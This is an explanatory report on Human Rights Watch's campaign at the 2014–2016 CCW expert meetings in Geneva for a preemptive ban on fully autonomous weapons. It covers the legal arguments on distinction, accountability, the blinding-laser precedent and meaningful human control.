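# Human Rights Watch at the Geneva expert meetings on autonomous weapons, 2014–2016

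## How autonomous weapons came before the CCW, and what Human Rights Watch wanted

Between 2014 and 2016, governments met three times in Geneva to discuss weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. Human Rights Watch (HRW), a non-governmental organisation (NGO) based in New York, took part in all three meetings. It wanted a treaty banning these weapons. As a step towards one, it wanted states to replace their informal talks with a formal working body, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In December 2016, states agreed to create that group.

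HRW calls the weapons "fully autonomous weapons". Campaigners also say "killer robots", and CCW documents use "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, which states had still not defined when the three meetings ended. HRW meant a weapon that, once activated, would select and engage targets without meaningful human control over the choice of targets and each individual attack. How much control counts as "meaningful" also became a subject of debate.

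South Korea has placed a Samsung sentry robot, the SGR-1, on its border with North Korea. Its sensors detect movement and alert a command centre, where soldiers judge whether the person is a threat and decide whether to fire the robot's machine gun or grenade launcher. Human Rights Watch's *Should machines be permitted to take a human life?* (2014) classes the SGR-1 as a precursor. It would be a fully autonomous weapon if it fired without waiting for the soldiers. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), the NGO campaign's account of the third meeting, says that sixteen states, including the United States, Russia and Israel, had by then affirmed that no lethal autonomous weapons system yet existed. HRW was therefore asking for a preemptive ban, one that states adopt before anyone uses the weapon.

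### "Losing Humanity" and the campaign

HRW first made its case in November 2012 in *Losing Humanity*, a report it produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report's main legal argument was that machines would lack the human judgement needed to follow two rules of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, and the rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. *Losing Humanity* also argued that a robot has no compassion to restrain it, and that after an unlawful killing there might be nobody a court could fairly hold responsible. HRW concluded that states should adopt a treaty prohibiting the development, production and use of these weapons.

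These were forecasts about machines that nobody had built, and others forecast the opposite. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, held that autonomous weapons, "if done properly", might obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. HRW also had a moral objection that did not depend on the forecasts, and it put this objection first when it addressed CCW delegates a year after the report (Human Rights Watch, 2013). It said that robotic weapons should not make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, however well they performed. It put the legal objection second and in softer terms, saying that the weapons were "likely to run afoul" of humanitarian law.

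In late 2012 HRW, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (a group of scientists and academics) and other NGOs formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign held its first press conference in April 2013. It had 44 member organisations in 22 countries by that November, and 51 in 24 countries when Wareham (2014) addressed the first Geneva meeting.

From then on, HRW staff appeared in Geneva in different roles. Bonnie Docherty, who worked for both HRW and the Harvard clinic, led the writing of the legal papers. Steve Goose, the director of HRW's arms division, spoke for HRW. Mary Wareham, also on HRW's staff, coordinated the campaign and spoke for the coalition.

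The simplest way to tell an HRW statement from a campaign statement is to check the capacity in which the speaker claims to speak. A November 2013 document on HRW's website contains one of each. The HRW speaker discusses incendiary weapons and their use in Syria, then explosive weapons in towns, and then autonomous weapons, for which the speaker wants five days of talks. The speaker then introduces Wareham, "my Human Rights Watch colleague". Wareham speaks "in my capacity as coordinator", gives the size of the coalition, discusses only killer robots, and supports the proposed mandate without asking for more days. Wareham's affiliation proves little by itself, because the heading of the May 2014 campaign statement puts "HRW" after Wareham's name even though the statement is made on behalf of all 51 organisations.

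The same caution applies to the record of the meetings. The fullest accounts are the campaign's reports on activities, which Wareham wrote partly from notes by Docherty and her students. They quote many states, but they come from campaigners who took part in the meetings.

### Why the CCW

Governments first debated autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council. On 30 May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report there on lethal autonomous robots and called for national moratoria on them. Twenty states responded. Several of them, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the CCW to take up the matter, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2014). That October sixteen states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, also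 supported taking it to the CCW.

The move took the question out of a human rights forum and into one built around the law of armed conflict. The CCW is a framework treaty. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, explains that the main text holds general provisions while the actual bans and restrictions sit in protocols attached to it. There are five, covering:

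- fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body
- mines and booby traps
- incendiary weapons
- blinding lasers
- explosive remnants of war

A state that joins the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) must accept at least two of its protocols. Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol on a weapon that the existing ones do not cover. HRW wanted a Protocol VI on fully autonomous weapons.

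Two other legal terms recur in the Geneva debates. The CCW's preamble contains a version of the Martens Clause, under which people in cases that no treaty covers stay under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a separate treaty of 1977, obliges its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. (A British NGO in the campaign took the name Article 36, so a reference to "Article 36" may mean either.)

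The CCW's parties meet every year, and about every five years they hold a Review Conference, which decides the treaty's future work. By firm practice, they decide by consensus, although the 1980 treaty does not use the word and lets a majority of at least eighteen parties call a conference on a new protocol. Ebo and Prizeman, both UN disarmament officials, write in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) that consensus means no state formally objects. A state can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text, but a single objection can stop a decision. Ebo and Prizeman judge that the practice has helped bring militarily significant states into the CCW but has also made substantive progress difficult.

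HRW saw reasons to work through the CCW. Its members included all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, as well as Israel and South Korea, which were working on autonomous weapons. Its protocol on blinding lasers was also a precedent for banning a weapon in advance. But HRW also knew that the CCW could fail to produce strong rules. After the CCW agreed only weak rules on landmines in 1996, Canada launched the process that led to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. After the CCW failed to deal with cluster munitions in 2006, Norway launched the process that led to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. By 2016 Wareham openly named a move to another forum as the fallback if the CCW stalled.

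NGOs attend as observers and have no part in the consensus. Under the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), an NGO may attend public meetings and supply written papers, but it may speak only if the presiding officer invites it and the meeting approves. These limits caused campaigners little trouble for most of the period. At the first meeting on autonomous weapons, the campaign had its own nameplate and spoke in plenary. But NGO participation still depends on states' goodwill. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure without new limits on NGO participation, and the annual meeting had to proceed informally.

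### The mandate of November 2013

Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French disarmament ambassador, chaired the CCW's annual meeting in 2013 and on 11 November proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts for the following year. *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (Gandenberger, 2013) describes the bargaining that followed. Gandenberger wrote for Reaching Critical Will, a programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which co-founded the campaign. Cuba wanted to delete the reference to "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies. That also failed, so the wording still emphasised future weapons rather than those armed forces already had. India secured a phrase tying the talks to the "objectives and purposes" of the CCW.

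States adopted the mandate by consensus on 15 November. It required the chair to hold an informal meeting from 13 to 16 May 2014 on questions about "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The four days allotted were one fewer than the minimum HRW had called for. The chair would then report to the next annual meeting "under his own responsibility", "objectively reflecting the discussions held". The mandate did not call for negotiations or even recommendations.

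Wareham stresses that the mandate came one year after *Losing Humanity*, which was quick for a body that any member could block. But several of the states that asked in May 2013 for the CCW to take up the issue, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, did not support a ban, so agreement to hold talks there did not indicate support for HRW's aim.

### What a formal group would change

HRW and the campaign put so much effort into a question of procedure because the mandate was modest. An informal meeting of experts can only discuss a subject, and its report is the chair's own. In May 2014 Simon-Michel circulated a draft report on the last afternoon, made small corrections and closed the meeting. Delegations did not debate the text because it did not bind them.

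A GGE takes its mandate from the annual meeting or the Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *meetings and documents*, that mandate can be to negotiate a new protocol or only to study one weapon or problem. A GGE's work can also contribute directly to a decision. The draft rules for the 2006 Review Conference made the GGE's draft proposals the "basic proposals" on which the conference would work, a standing that a chair's summary did not have.

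Wareham (2015) makes the campaign's fullest case for a GGE in *Report on Activities*. She points out that the CCW had used such groups for two decades, on landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions. A GGE would be open to all states and to NGOs, its key documents would appear in all the official UN languages, and it would work toward an outcome.

Some of these arguments were weaker than they looked. The informal meetings were already open, and thirteen states that had never signed the CCW attended the 2015 one, along with fifty campaigners. Some translation was available too, since the chair's discussion paper and programme for that meeting came out in the official languages, but it was less dependable. Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons* records that in November 2014 the chair of the annual meeting proposed informal talks "with documentation" and nobody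 objected, yet the adopted mandate left documentation out. A GGE would mainly add formal status and the expectation of a result. HRW's plan needed a GGE, but forming one would not guarantee a result, because states would keep the veto and could limit the group to study.

The timetable for that plan kept slipping. In November 2013 HRW urged states to return in one year and agree to start negotiations. By May 2014 the campaign was asking for something less, a GGE "with a view to negotiations". That November states renewed the informal mandate instead; India saw no need to change it, and Russia doubted whether the talks should continue. In June 2015 the campaign wanted a GGE to prepare the late 2016 Review Conference to adopt a negotiating mandate. States again chose an informal meeting, but unlike at the first two, they allowed participants to agree by consensus on recommendations to the Review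 Conference.

| Informal meeting | Dates | Chair | Countries attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13–16 May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel (France) | 87 |
| Second | 13–17 April 2015 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 90 |
| Third | 11–15 April 2016 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 94 |

The attendance figures come from the campaign. For 2014, its report gives 87 countries in the overview but 86 (74 parties and signatories and 12 observer states) in the main text.

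## May 2014 and April 2015: whether existing law is enough, and who would answer for unlawful deaths

HRW and the Harvard clinic prepared a new report for each of the first two meetings. In 2014 they argued that fully autonomous weapons would threaten human rights as well as the law of war. In 2015 they asked whom a court could punish when such a weapon killed unlawfully. Most of the lawyers the chair invited to speak in 2014 thought existing law was enough to govern these weapons.

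### Human rights and policing

Human Rights Watch's *Keep Killer Robots Out of Policing* (2014), a press release issued the day before the first meeting opened, announced a 26-page report on policing, a use of autonomous weapons that the debate had mostly ignored. Police could use autonomous robots against criminals, rioters or peaceful protesters, and governments could use them in counter-terrorism operations that fall short of armed conflict. International human rights law governs such uses, and it generally permits less force than humanitarian law does.

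*Shaking the Foundations*, the 2014 report by Human Rights Watch (HRW), starts from the right to life. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, forbids "arbitrary" killing. Drawing on UN standards for police from 1979 and 1990, HRW set out three conditions that must all be met for force to be lawful. It must be necessary to protect life, a last resort, and proportionate to the threat.

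HRW expected a robot to have trouble with all three. A sensor can detect a gun, but judging whether someone means to use it may depend on tone of voice, expression or posture. Someone who doesn't know how to behave in front of a machine may also look threatening by accident. A police officer can often talk a person down or restrain them, and HRW thought a robot was unlikely to do either. An officer chooses the right amount of force by weighing things like the suspect's mental state and demands, and no programmer could foresee every combination.

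The report also argues that even hardened troops sometimes turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, and that a ruler with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about this. As evidence that people resist killing, HRW cites S.L.A. Marshall's claim that usually only 15 to 20 percent of American troops in the Second World War would fire at the enemy. Historians have disputed that figure, but the argument about rulers holds as long as some soldiers would refuse the order.

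The report adds less about war. The right to life still applies in wartime, but many lawyers use humanitarian law to decide which killings are arbitrary. HRW therefore returned to distinction and proportionality, which *Losing Humanity* had already covered. The report's new material mostly concerned policing, while the CCW is a treaty about weapons of war. According to Wareham, the United States told the 2014 meeting that humanitarian law was the relevant framework. Mexico wanted human rights law considered too, because states might use the weapons outside armed conflict.

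HRW also invoked the right to a remedy, which requires states to investigate serious violations, prosecute those responsible and give victims a way to seek redress. It doubted that states could do this when a machine had chosen the target, and it devoted its entire report the next year to that problem.

HRW used the principle of human dignity to give the moral objection it had put to CCW delegates in 2013 a basis in human rights law. A machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means, so in HRW's view letting it decide to kill fails to respect the victim, however accurate it is. Canada objected at the 2015 meeting by asking about the dignity of the people whose lives such weapons might save. The United States had denied in 2014 that machines make decisions, with its delegates saying that they match inputs against criteria humans have set. On that view, a robot can no more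 disrespect a victim than a missile can, and whoever launched it is responsible for any disrespect.

Much of the rest of the report is prediction, and Human Rights Watch conceded that "it is impossible to know where science will lead". It asked states to act anyway, citing the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under that principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm.

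### The legal panels of May 2014

Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School told delegates on 14 May that a ban might itself cause civilian deaths, a possibility that would weaken the argument for banning the weapons as a precaution. Waxman said that autonomous weapons could reduce mistakes and would not act out of emotion. Waxman also said that existing humanitarian law already regulated new technology and that a ban was "not only unnecessary, but inappropriate". Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy agreed that the law was adequate and that the weapons were not inherently illegal. Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva assumed that computers would one day be able to tell civilians from combatants, and said that they would process information faster than people and would not commit rape. But Sassòli also said that the weapons must be predictable.

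Docherty answered from the floor the next morning, 15 May. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, she told delegates that other legal experts disagreed with the panel. She saw little prospect of a machine complying with the law. She said the law requires someone to weigh civilian harm against military gain at the time of the attack, when no human would be involved, rather than when the commander deploys the robot. This timing also matters for the question of blame.

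Some lawyers had suggested limiting the weapons to narrow circumstances. Docherty replied that this assumed armies would always obey the law. She said some have little regard for it, and others might be tempted to break it in a desperate situation once they had the weapons. Heather Roff of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control responded to Sassòli's example by pointing out that rape in war is often state policy, which removing soldiers' emotions would not change.

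Docherty and the panel also disagreed about the Martens Clause. She argued that the clause applies because no specific rule covers fully autonomous weapons, and that the weapons threaten to breach both parts of it. She said the principles of humanity call for compassion and the ability to protect people, both of which a robot would lack, and that the prospect of machines deciding who dies "shocks the conscience of many". Melzer said the clause is not a binding rule, and Waxman said it imposes no additional requirements. The United States said the clause merely restates that customary principles apply where no specific law exists. The US delegates added that if public opinion could make a weapon unlawful, the law would change whenever opinion did.

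The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave Docherty partial support. It recalled that the International Court of Justice had called the Martens Clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in technology, and said that the clause represents customary law. This is a stronger reply to Melzer than to Waxman, because a clause can bind states without prohibiting any particular weapon. In 2015, Greece's delegate asked what the legal basis for a ban would be if autonomous weapons could fully comply with humanitarian law. The delegate could think only of the Martens Clause, and doubted that such a general principle was enough to lead to new binding rules.

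But states can agree to ban a weapon without showing that it is already illegal. Docherty was asking for a new treaty because she thought existing law inadequate. The clause can be a reason to adopt one, even if Waxman is right about what it requires today.

The governments that spoke took a range of positions:

- Israel called it "unfounded" to argue that machines could never reach certain capabilities. It wanted states to assess each system case by case. Humans could limit a weapon's territory, targets and tasks, and program it to wait for instructions when a situation was unclear.
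- The United States asked who bore the burden of proving that a weapon was unlawful in itself, and saw no customary rule against autonomy.
- The United Kingdom said that unrestricted use would be unlawful if the weapons could not comply with humanitarian law, but that a state might use one where no civilians were present, with a high level of human oversight. It had no plans to develop them.
- Germany challenged the panel, saying that even a lawful weapon may not be used in ways that violate key principles of humanitarian law. In 2015 it went further and said that the technical capability to comply "will not be possible".
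- Pakistan called the weapon "a killing machine" rather than an ordinary weapon, thought it "highly debatable" to apply the same law to it, and wanted a ban.

### One unlawful killing

Human Rights Watch's 38-page report *Mind the Gap* (2015) examines the ways a court might hold someone liable for an unlawful killing by a fully autonomous weapon. For example, an army might send a robot into a town to fight insurgents, and the robot might shoot a civilian it had no lawful reason to attack, although nobody intended or foresaw the killing.

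Prosecuting the robot would make no sense. A crime requires both an unlawful act and a guilty state of mind, and the robot has no intentions. International criminal courts generally try only human beings, and a machine cannot suffer from punishment or learn from it.

The operator would be guilty if he or she had sent the robot to kill civilians, but in this case the operator did not. A court could still ask whether the decision to deploy the robot amounted to an intention to attack indiscriminately. Even in a case with criminal intent, the operator and the programmers could blame each other.

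The commander might be liable under the doctrine of command responsibility, which punishes superiors for failing to deal with their subordinates' crimes. A prosecutor has to show that:

- a subordinate committed a crime
- the superior had effective control over the subordinate
- the superior knew of the crime, or had reason to know
- the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it

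HRW treats the robot as the subordinate and finds a problem with each element of command responsibility. The robot has no guilty mind, so it has not committed a crime. The commander might lose contact with it or be unable to react fast enough to stop it, and punishing it afterwards would be pointless.

Knowledge is the most complicated element. The commander would know of the attack in advance only if the robot reported its target first. If the commander could then review and veto the strike, the robot would not be fully autonomous in HRW's sense. Otherwise a court would ask whether the commander had information alarming enough to call for an inquiry. An earlier unlawful killing might count, but HRW asks whether the warning would cover only that robot or every robot of the same model. It also asks whether the warning would cover only mistakes about who is a civilian or disproportionate attacks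 as well.

HRW applies the same analysis to the programmer, who did not intend the shooting and probably knew less than the commander about conditions in the town. *Shaking the Foundations* had already cited the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compared blaming the programmer to holding parents responsible for children who have left their care.

That leaves a civil suit, in which the victim's family would seek damages. HRW concentrates on American law, reasoning that victims who could not win in such a plaintiff-friendly system would be unlikely to win elsewhere. The US military would probably be immune, since its immunity covers policy decisions, combat activities and claims that arise abroad. The manufacturer would share much of that protection, and would be immune if the government had approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company had not hidden a known danger.

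Even without immunity, the family would have to prove that the robot was defective. A civilian's death would not be enough to prove this, because humanitarian law tolerates some incidental deaths. Courts did not seem to have applied the law on manufacturing defects to software. To show that the design was defective, the family might need to compare it with a safer alternative, which might not exist for a new kind of weapon. The family would also have to pay technical experts and might find that the government treated the technology as a state secret.

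A no-fault scheme would avoid these problems by paying anyone who could prove harm, as the United States does for people injured by vaccines. Human Rights Watch doubted that many governments would agree to one. It also objected that such schemes exist to support dangerous products with social value, and it did not accept that these weapons had enough social value to qualify. Its main objection was that compensation without a finding of fault is not accountability, because it would do little to deter future killings and would not recognise that someone had wronged the victim.

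### How real is the gap?

The civil liability part of this argument also applies to ordinary weapons. HRW's own example is Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. Humans decided to fire, yet immunity still prevented the passengers' heirs from suing either the US government or the maker of the air-defence weapon. Banning autonomous weapons would not remove that obstacle.

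HRW has a better case on criminal law, because it identifies something that autonomous weapons would change. When a soldier murders a civilian, a court can try the soldier even if the commander is blameless. If a robot replaced the soldier, there would be no soldier to try. HRW adds that the robot could then repeat its unlawful acts until someone had enough warning to have a duty to stop it.

Philosophers had worked on the problem before HRW did. Andreas Matthias wrote about a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Heyns concluded from it in 2013 that if nobody can be responsible for what a robot does, states should treat its use as unethical and unlawful.

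Thilo Marauhn of the University of Giessen gave the most direct answer in Geneva, telling delegates on 15 May 2014 that responsibility was mainly a matter of command and control and that the decisive moment was "the launching of the attack". He said a programmer, commander or civilian supervisor would not escape the law. Israel similarly said in 2015 that the humans who develop and employ such a weapon are responsible for making sure it operates lawfully. Michael Schmitt, a leading critic of HRW among military lawyers, had also argued in 2013 that a person who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them, as is a superior who should have known.

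HRW accepts that people who intend a crime can be convicted. It disagrees with Marauhn about killings that nobody intended or foresaw. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control replied to Marauhn that launching a weapon is not the final decision if the machine chooses its target afterwards. HRW told the same session that it had "serious doubts" about accountability.

Marauhn's rule identifies whose conduct investigators should examine, but does not make that person guilty. A commander who sent a robot known to be erratic into a crowded town could be convicted even under HRW's own analysis. But if the robot had passed every reasonable test, the commander may have done nothing wrong. HRW notes that the commander could always have chosen not to deploy the robot, but says that holding it back when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it.

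Existing weapons raise the same difficulty. Australia asked the 2014 panel about command responsibility when a guided weapon malfunctions and misses its target. If nobody was at fault, there may be no one to convict in that case either. The size of the accountability gap therefore depends on how often autonomous weapons would kill in ways nobody could have foreseen. Roff thought their behaviour was unpredictable by definition, while Israel expected them to be more predictable than soldiers. Neither had any record of their use to cite, since the weapons did not exist.

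Kenneth Anderson and Waxman made a broader criticism in their 2013 paper on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons. They argued that trying individuals is only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that it would be a mistake to give up a weapon that reduced civilian deaths so that there would always be someone to prosecute. HRW itself says that the state using the weapon could be held responsible "relatively easily". It insists on personal liability because punishing individuals deters others and gives victims some justice. That position would be hard to defend if autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians. But HRW did not accept that they would, and as long as that is in doubt, having no one to prosecute is a real drawback.

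Critics had also proposed limiting the weapons to places where such deaths would be rare. "Not every battlespace contains civilians," Schmitt wrote. HRW answered that defenders of cluster munitions used to say an army could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas.

### Rights and weapons reviews in April 2015

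Governments discussed HRW's question about accountability at the second meeting. Norway warned that an accountability gap would have serious consequences, and France said that humanitarian law needs criminal law to support it. The United Kingdom described its own chain of accountability and saw "no reason to believe" that humanitarian law could not deal with further automation. These statements, which Wareham summarises, do not show that *Mind the Gap* prompted the discussion, because several states had already raised accountability in 2014.

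In 2014 Docherty spoke from the floor, and all eighteen invited experts were men. The campaign complained and gave the new chair, Michael Biontino, a list of women he could invite. Ten of the thirty speakers in 2015 were women, including Docherty. She spoke in a personal capacity on 16 April, alongside Heyns, about the rights to life and to a remedy and the principle of dignity. The United States replied in that session that autonomous weapons might be useful in peacekeeping or to deter human rights violations. Ireland thought that human rights bodies should take up the subject as well. Human Rights Watch and the clinic have since extended the 2014 analysis to three more human rights obligations and principles.

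The legal panel had met the day before, and two of its three speakers, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, again argued that existing law was sufficient. They recommended Article 36 reviews, the national legal checks on new weapons, instead of a ban. Melzer had suggested in 2014 that governments develop common guidance for these reviews. The United States now proposed, as an interim step, that states agree on a document setting out a review process for all weapons.

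Docherty had answered for HRW in 2014 that many states do not carry out reviews, and that few if any do so transparently. She thought that reviews could complement a ban by showing when a technology was about to fall under it, but could not replace one. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC, the panel's third speaker, encouraged all states to conduct reviews but warned that they might apply the law inconsistently. Pakistan called reviews "a purely national exercise". China asked why states had needed the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if Article 36 already existed.

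China's question shows the limit of the proposal. A review can stop one government from fielding a weapon it judges unlawful, but it does not require other governments to reach the same judgement. The review also tests a weapon against existing law, so it could not settle HRW's moral objection to machines deciding to kill.

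## November 2015 to April 2016: the blinding-laser precedent and meaningful human control

At the April 2015 meeting Jensen also drew on history, recalling that governments had once tried and failed to ban balloons and submarines as weapons. Jensen (2015) makes the argument at length in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling* ("LOAC" is the law of armed conflict). In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague considered a complete ban on launching projectiles from balloons, but settled for a five-year moratorium. A second conference renewed the moratorium in 1907, but Germany, Russia and France did not sign, and armies bombed from the air in the First World War. In 1921 Britain proposed a ban on submarines, which most other governments rejected. Jensen concludes that states should resist banning new weapons early, because existing law can guide them in developing the weapons lawfully.

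The submarine example is weak support for that conclusion. It shows that a ban on a useful weapon is hard to get, but not that Lord Balfour was wrong to propose one on Britain's behalf. He had warned that navies would use submarines to destroy merchant shipping illegally. Instead of a ban, governments agreed that a submarine must normally bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. By Jensen's own account, both sides in the Second World War almost completely disregarded this rule.

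Goose replied from the floor. According to Human Rights Watch, he questioned the relevance of "Professor Jensen's history lesson" and pointed to the more recent bans on blinding lasers (1995), antipersonnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). He said that military lawyers had called bans on landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unachievable, and that Boothby, who was on Jensen's panel, had been one of them in the case of cluster munitions.

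Only the laser ban closely matched what HRW was now asking for. States banned landmines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, after armies had used them for decades, but banned blinding lasers within the CCW before anyone had used them in war. Jensen accepts that blinding lasers are an exception, but calls other examples of such early regulation "extremely limited".

### How states banned blinding lasers

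HRW devoted its next legal paper to that exception. It released the 18-page paper (Human Rights Watch, 2015) on 9 November, four days before the CCW's annual meeting was due to decide whether to continue the talks on autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* traces the laser ban back to expert meetings the ICRC held between 1989 and 1991. In 1994 Sweden and the ICRC submitted working papers to a GGE preparing the CCW's First Review Conference. The ICRC also ran a public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by poison gas in the First World War, and HRW published its own report in September 1995. The United States, which had already invested in the technology, said it would join an emerging consensus if the new protocol did not restrict lasers for purposes such as targeting and range-finding. States adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995.

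HRW wanted states to follow the same route. It asked them to create a GGE that would meet for at least three weeks in 2016, to agree on a negotiating mandate at the Review Conference that December, and to conclude a protocol within one or two years.

The paper claims five similarities between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. In both cases, critics invoked the Martens Clause, feared for civilians, expected the weapons to spread, and thought that new law would resolve doubts about existing law. Supporters of a ban also had to reassure governments that it would not affect legitimate technology.

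The point about new law is the most useful reply to the lawyers who had told the Geneva meetings that existing law was enough. In 1995 India wanted a protocol because it thought that deliberately blinding people was already illegal. Sweden agreed about the law, but thought a general principle was too weak a basis for judging a particular new weapon. Argentina wanted a protocol because no treaty dealt with laser weapons. These governments could all support the protocol without first agreeing on what existing law required.

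HRW also compares how the two kinds of weapon might spread, and the parallel is close. The ICRC warned in 1995 that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. In July 2015 more than 3,000 artificial intelligence and robotics experts signed an open letter predicting that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". One participant in the ICRC's meetings had argued that advanced countries would keep a monopoly on blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most, and HRW says this reasoning helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had them.

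HRW offers less evidence about the Martens Clause. It quotes an ICRC lawyer and the European Parliament invoking the clause. Most of the speakers it quotes from the Review Conference simply called the lasers "inhumane" or something similar, and one of those speakers represented HRW.

### Where the analogy weakens

HRW acknowledges several differences between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. People objected to the lasers because of the injury they cause, while the objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine decides whom to kill. The main legal concern about lasers was unnecessary suffering, and for autonomous weapons it is the ability to distinguish civilians from combatants. HRW also concedes that a blinding laser is a specific type of weapon, whereas "fully autonomous weapon" covers a broad class, and that lasers would not have transformed warfare as autonomous weapons might.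 It concludes that these differences make a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent.

On 24 November, Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, published a reply, *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015). She combines her own study of past weapons bans with one by Sean Watts to produce twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. For example, it helps if the weapon is ineffective, if armies have another way to do the same job, if they have not yet adopted the weapon, and if others can detect violations. She finds that only one of the twelve, civil society engagement, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

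Blinding lasers met many of these conditions. States knew what they were giving up, and could often get the same military result with "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily. The protocol also let them use other lasers in combat, even ones that might blind someone by accident. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, might do things that no other weapon could, such as react faster than any human.

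HRW and Crootof partly address different questions. As HRW says, a weapon that could transform war may need a ban more than a blinding laser did, but states may also be less willing to give it up for the same reason. HRW's paper deals mainly with the need for a ban. Because the CCW works by consensus, HRW also had to persuade the states most interested in the weapons, and the laser precedent gives little guidance on how to do that.

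The most serious difficulty is that autonomy is a function that designers can add to many kinds of weapon. Protocol IV covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so an inspector can ask what a device is for. If the South Korean sentry robot stopped waiting for a soldier's permission to fire, it might look the same. Crootof doubts that anyone could reliably detect violations of a ban, partly because autonomy is hidden and partly because nobody had agreed where "full" autonomy begins. Crootof (2015) says in *The Killer Robots Are Here* that nobody had yet offered a coherent definition of autonomy in weapons for the purposes of the law of armed conflict.

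Human Rights Watch (2015) had answered the complaint about definitions at the second meeting that April, saying that negotiators settle what a treaty includes and excludes only at the end, so it was premature to demand a legal definition before discussing a ban. Gro Nystuen, whom the chair invited as an expert in 2016, also said that states usually agree on definitions at the end of negotiations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had told the 2015 meeting that defining autonomy was "straight-forward", and that experts could examine a weapon's hardware or software to see whether it allowed for human control. The United Kingdom was unconvinced, saying in 2016 that "it is too soon to ban something we cannot define".

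HRW is right that talks can begin without a definition, but a government needs some idea of which of its weapons a ban might cover before it agrees to negotiate one. Crootof supported HRW's request for a GGE because she thought the group could work out what made these weapons distinctive and how to regulate them, even if states would not prohibit them.

The laser ban also had critics. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on the law and security site Just Security, points out that international law forbids lasers designed to blind people but permits lasers that burn them to death. Costa Rica still used the ban as a precedent in April 2016, when it said states should prohibit autonomous weapons before anyone built them, as they had done with blinding lasers.

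### What a human would have to control

A treaty could specify the human control every weapon must have instead of listing devices. Gizmodo Australia credits the British NGO Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 memo to CCW delegates. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* quotes the chair's draft report on the first Geneva meeting, which recorded that many speakers thought the notion could be useful and that others wanted to study it further.

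*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, HRW's 16-page memorandum for the third meeting, repeats HRW's demand for human control over the choice of targets and each individual attack, and adds that controlling the overall operation is not enough. HRW borrows a fuller description of such control from Article 36, under which people control when, where and how a weapon is used, against whom or what, and with what effects.

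HRW gives moral, legal and practical reasons for this requirement. Its moral argument draws on the Holy See's idea of "prudential judgement", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. The Holy See said no algorithm could contain this ability. HRW also argues that people feel the weight of taking a life, and that their empathy can stop them only if they decide whether to fire. For the legal case, HRW repeats its earlier argument about distinction and proportionality. It could now also cite support from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which said in November 2015 that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control.

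The practical reason is that human control would close the accountability gap, because a person would choose each target and could answer for the choice. HRW adds that if the law required control, a court could convict a commander for using a weapon without human control, even if the weapon had harmed nobody unlawfully. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the commander should have foreseen a particular killing.

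### Control in other areas of law

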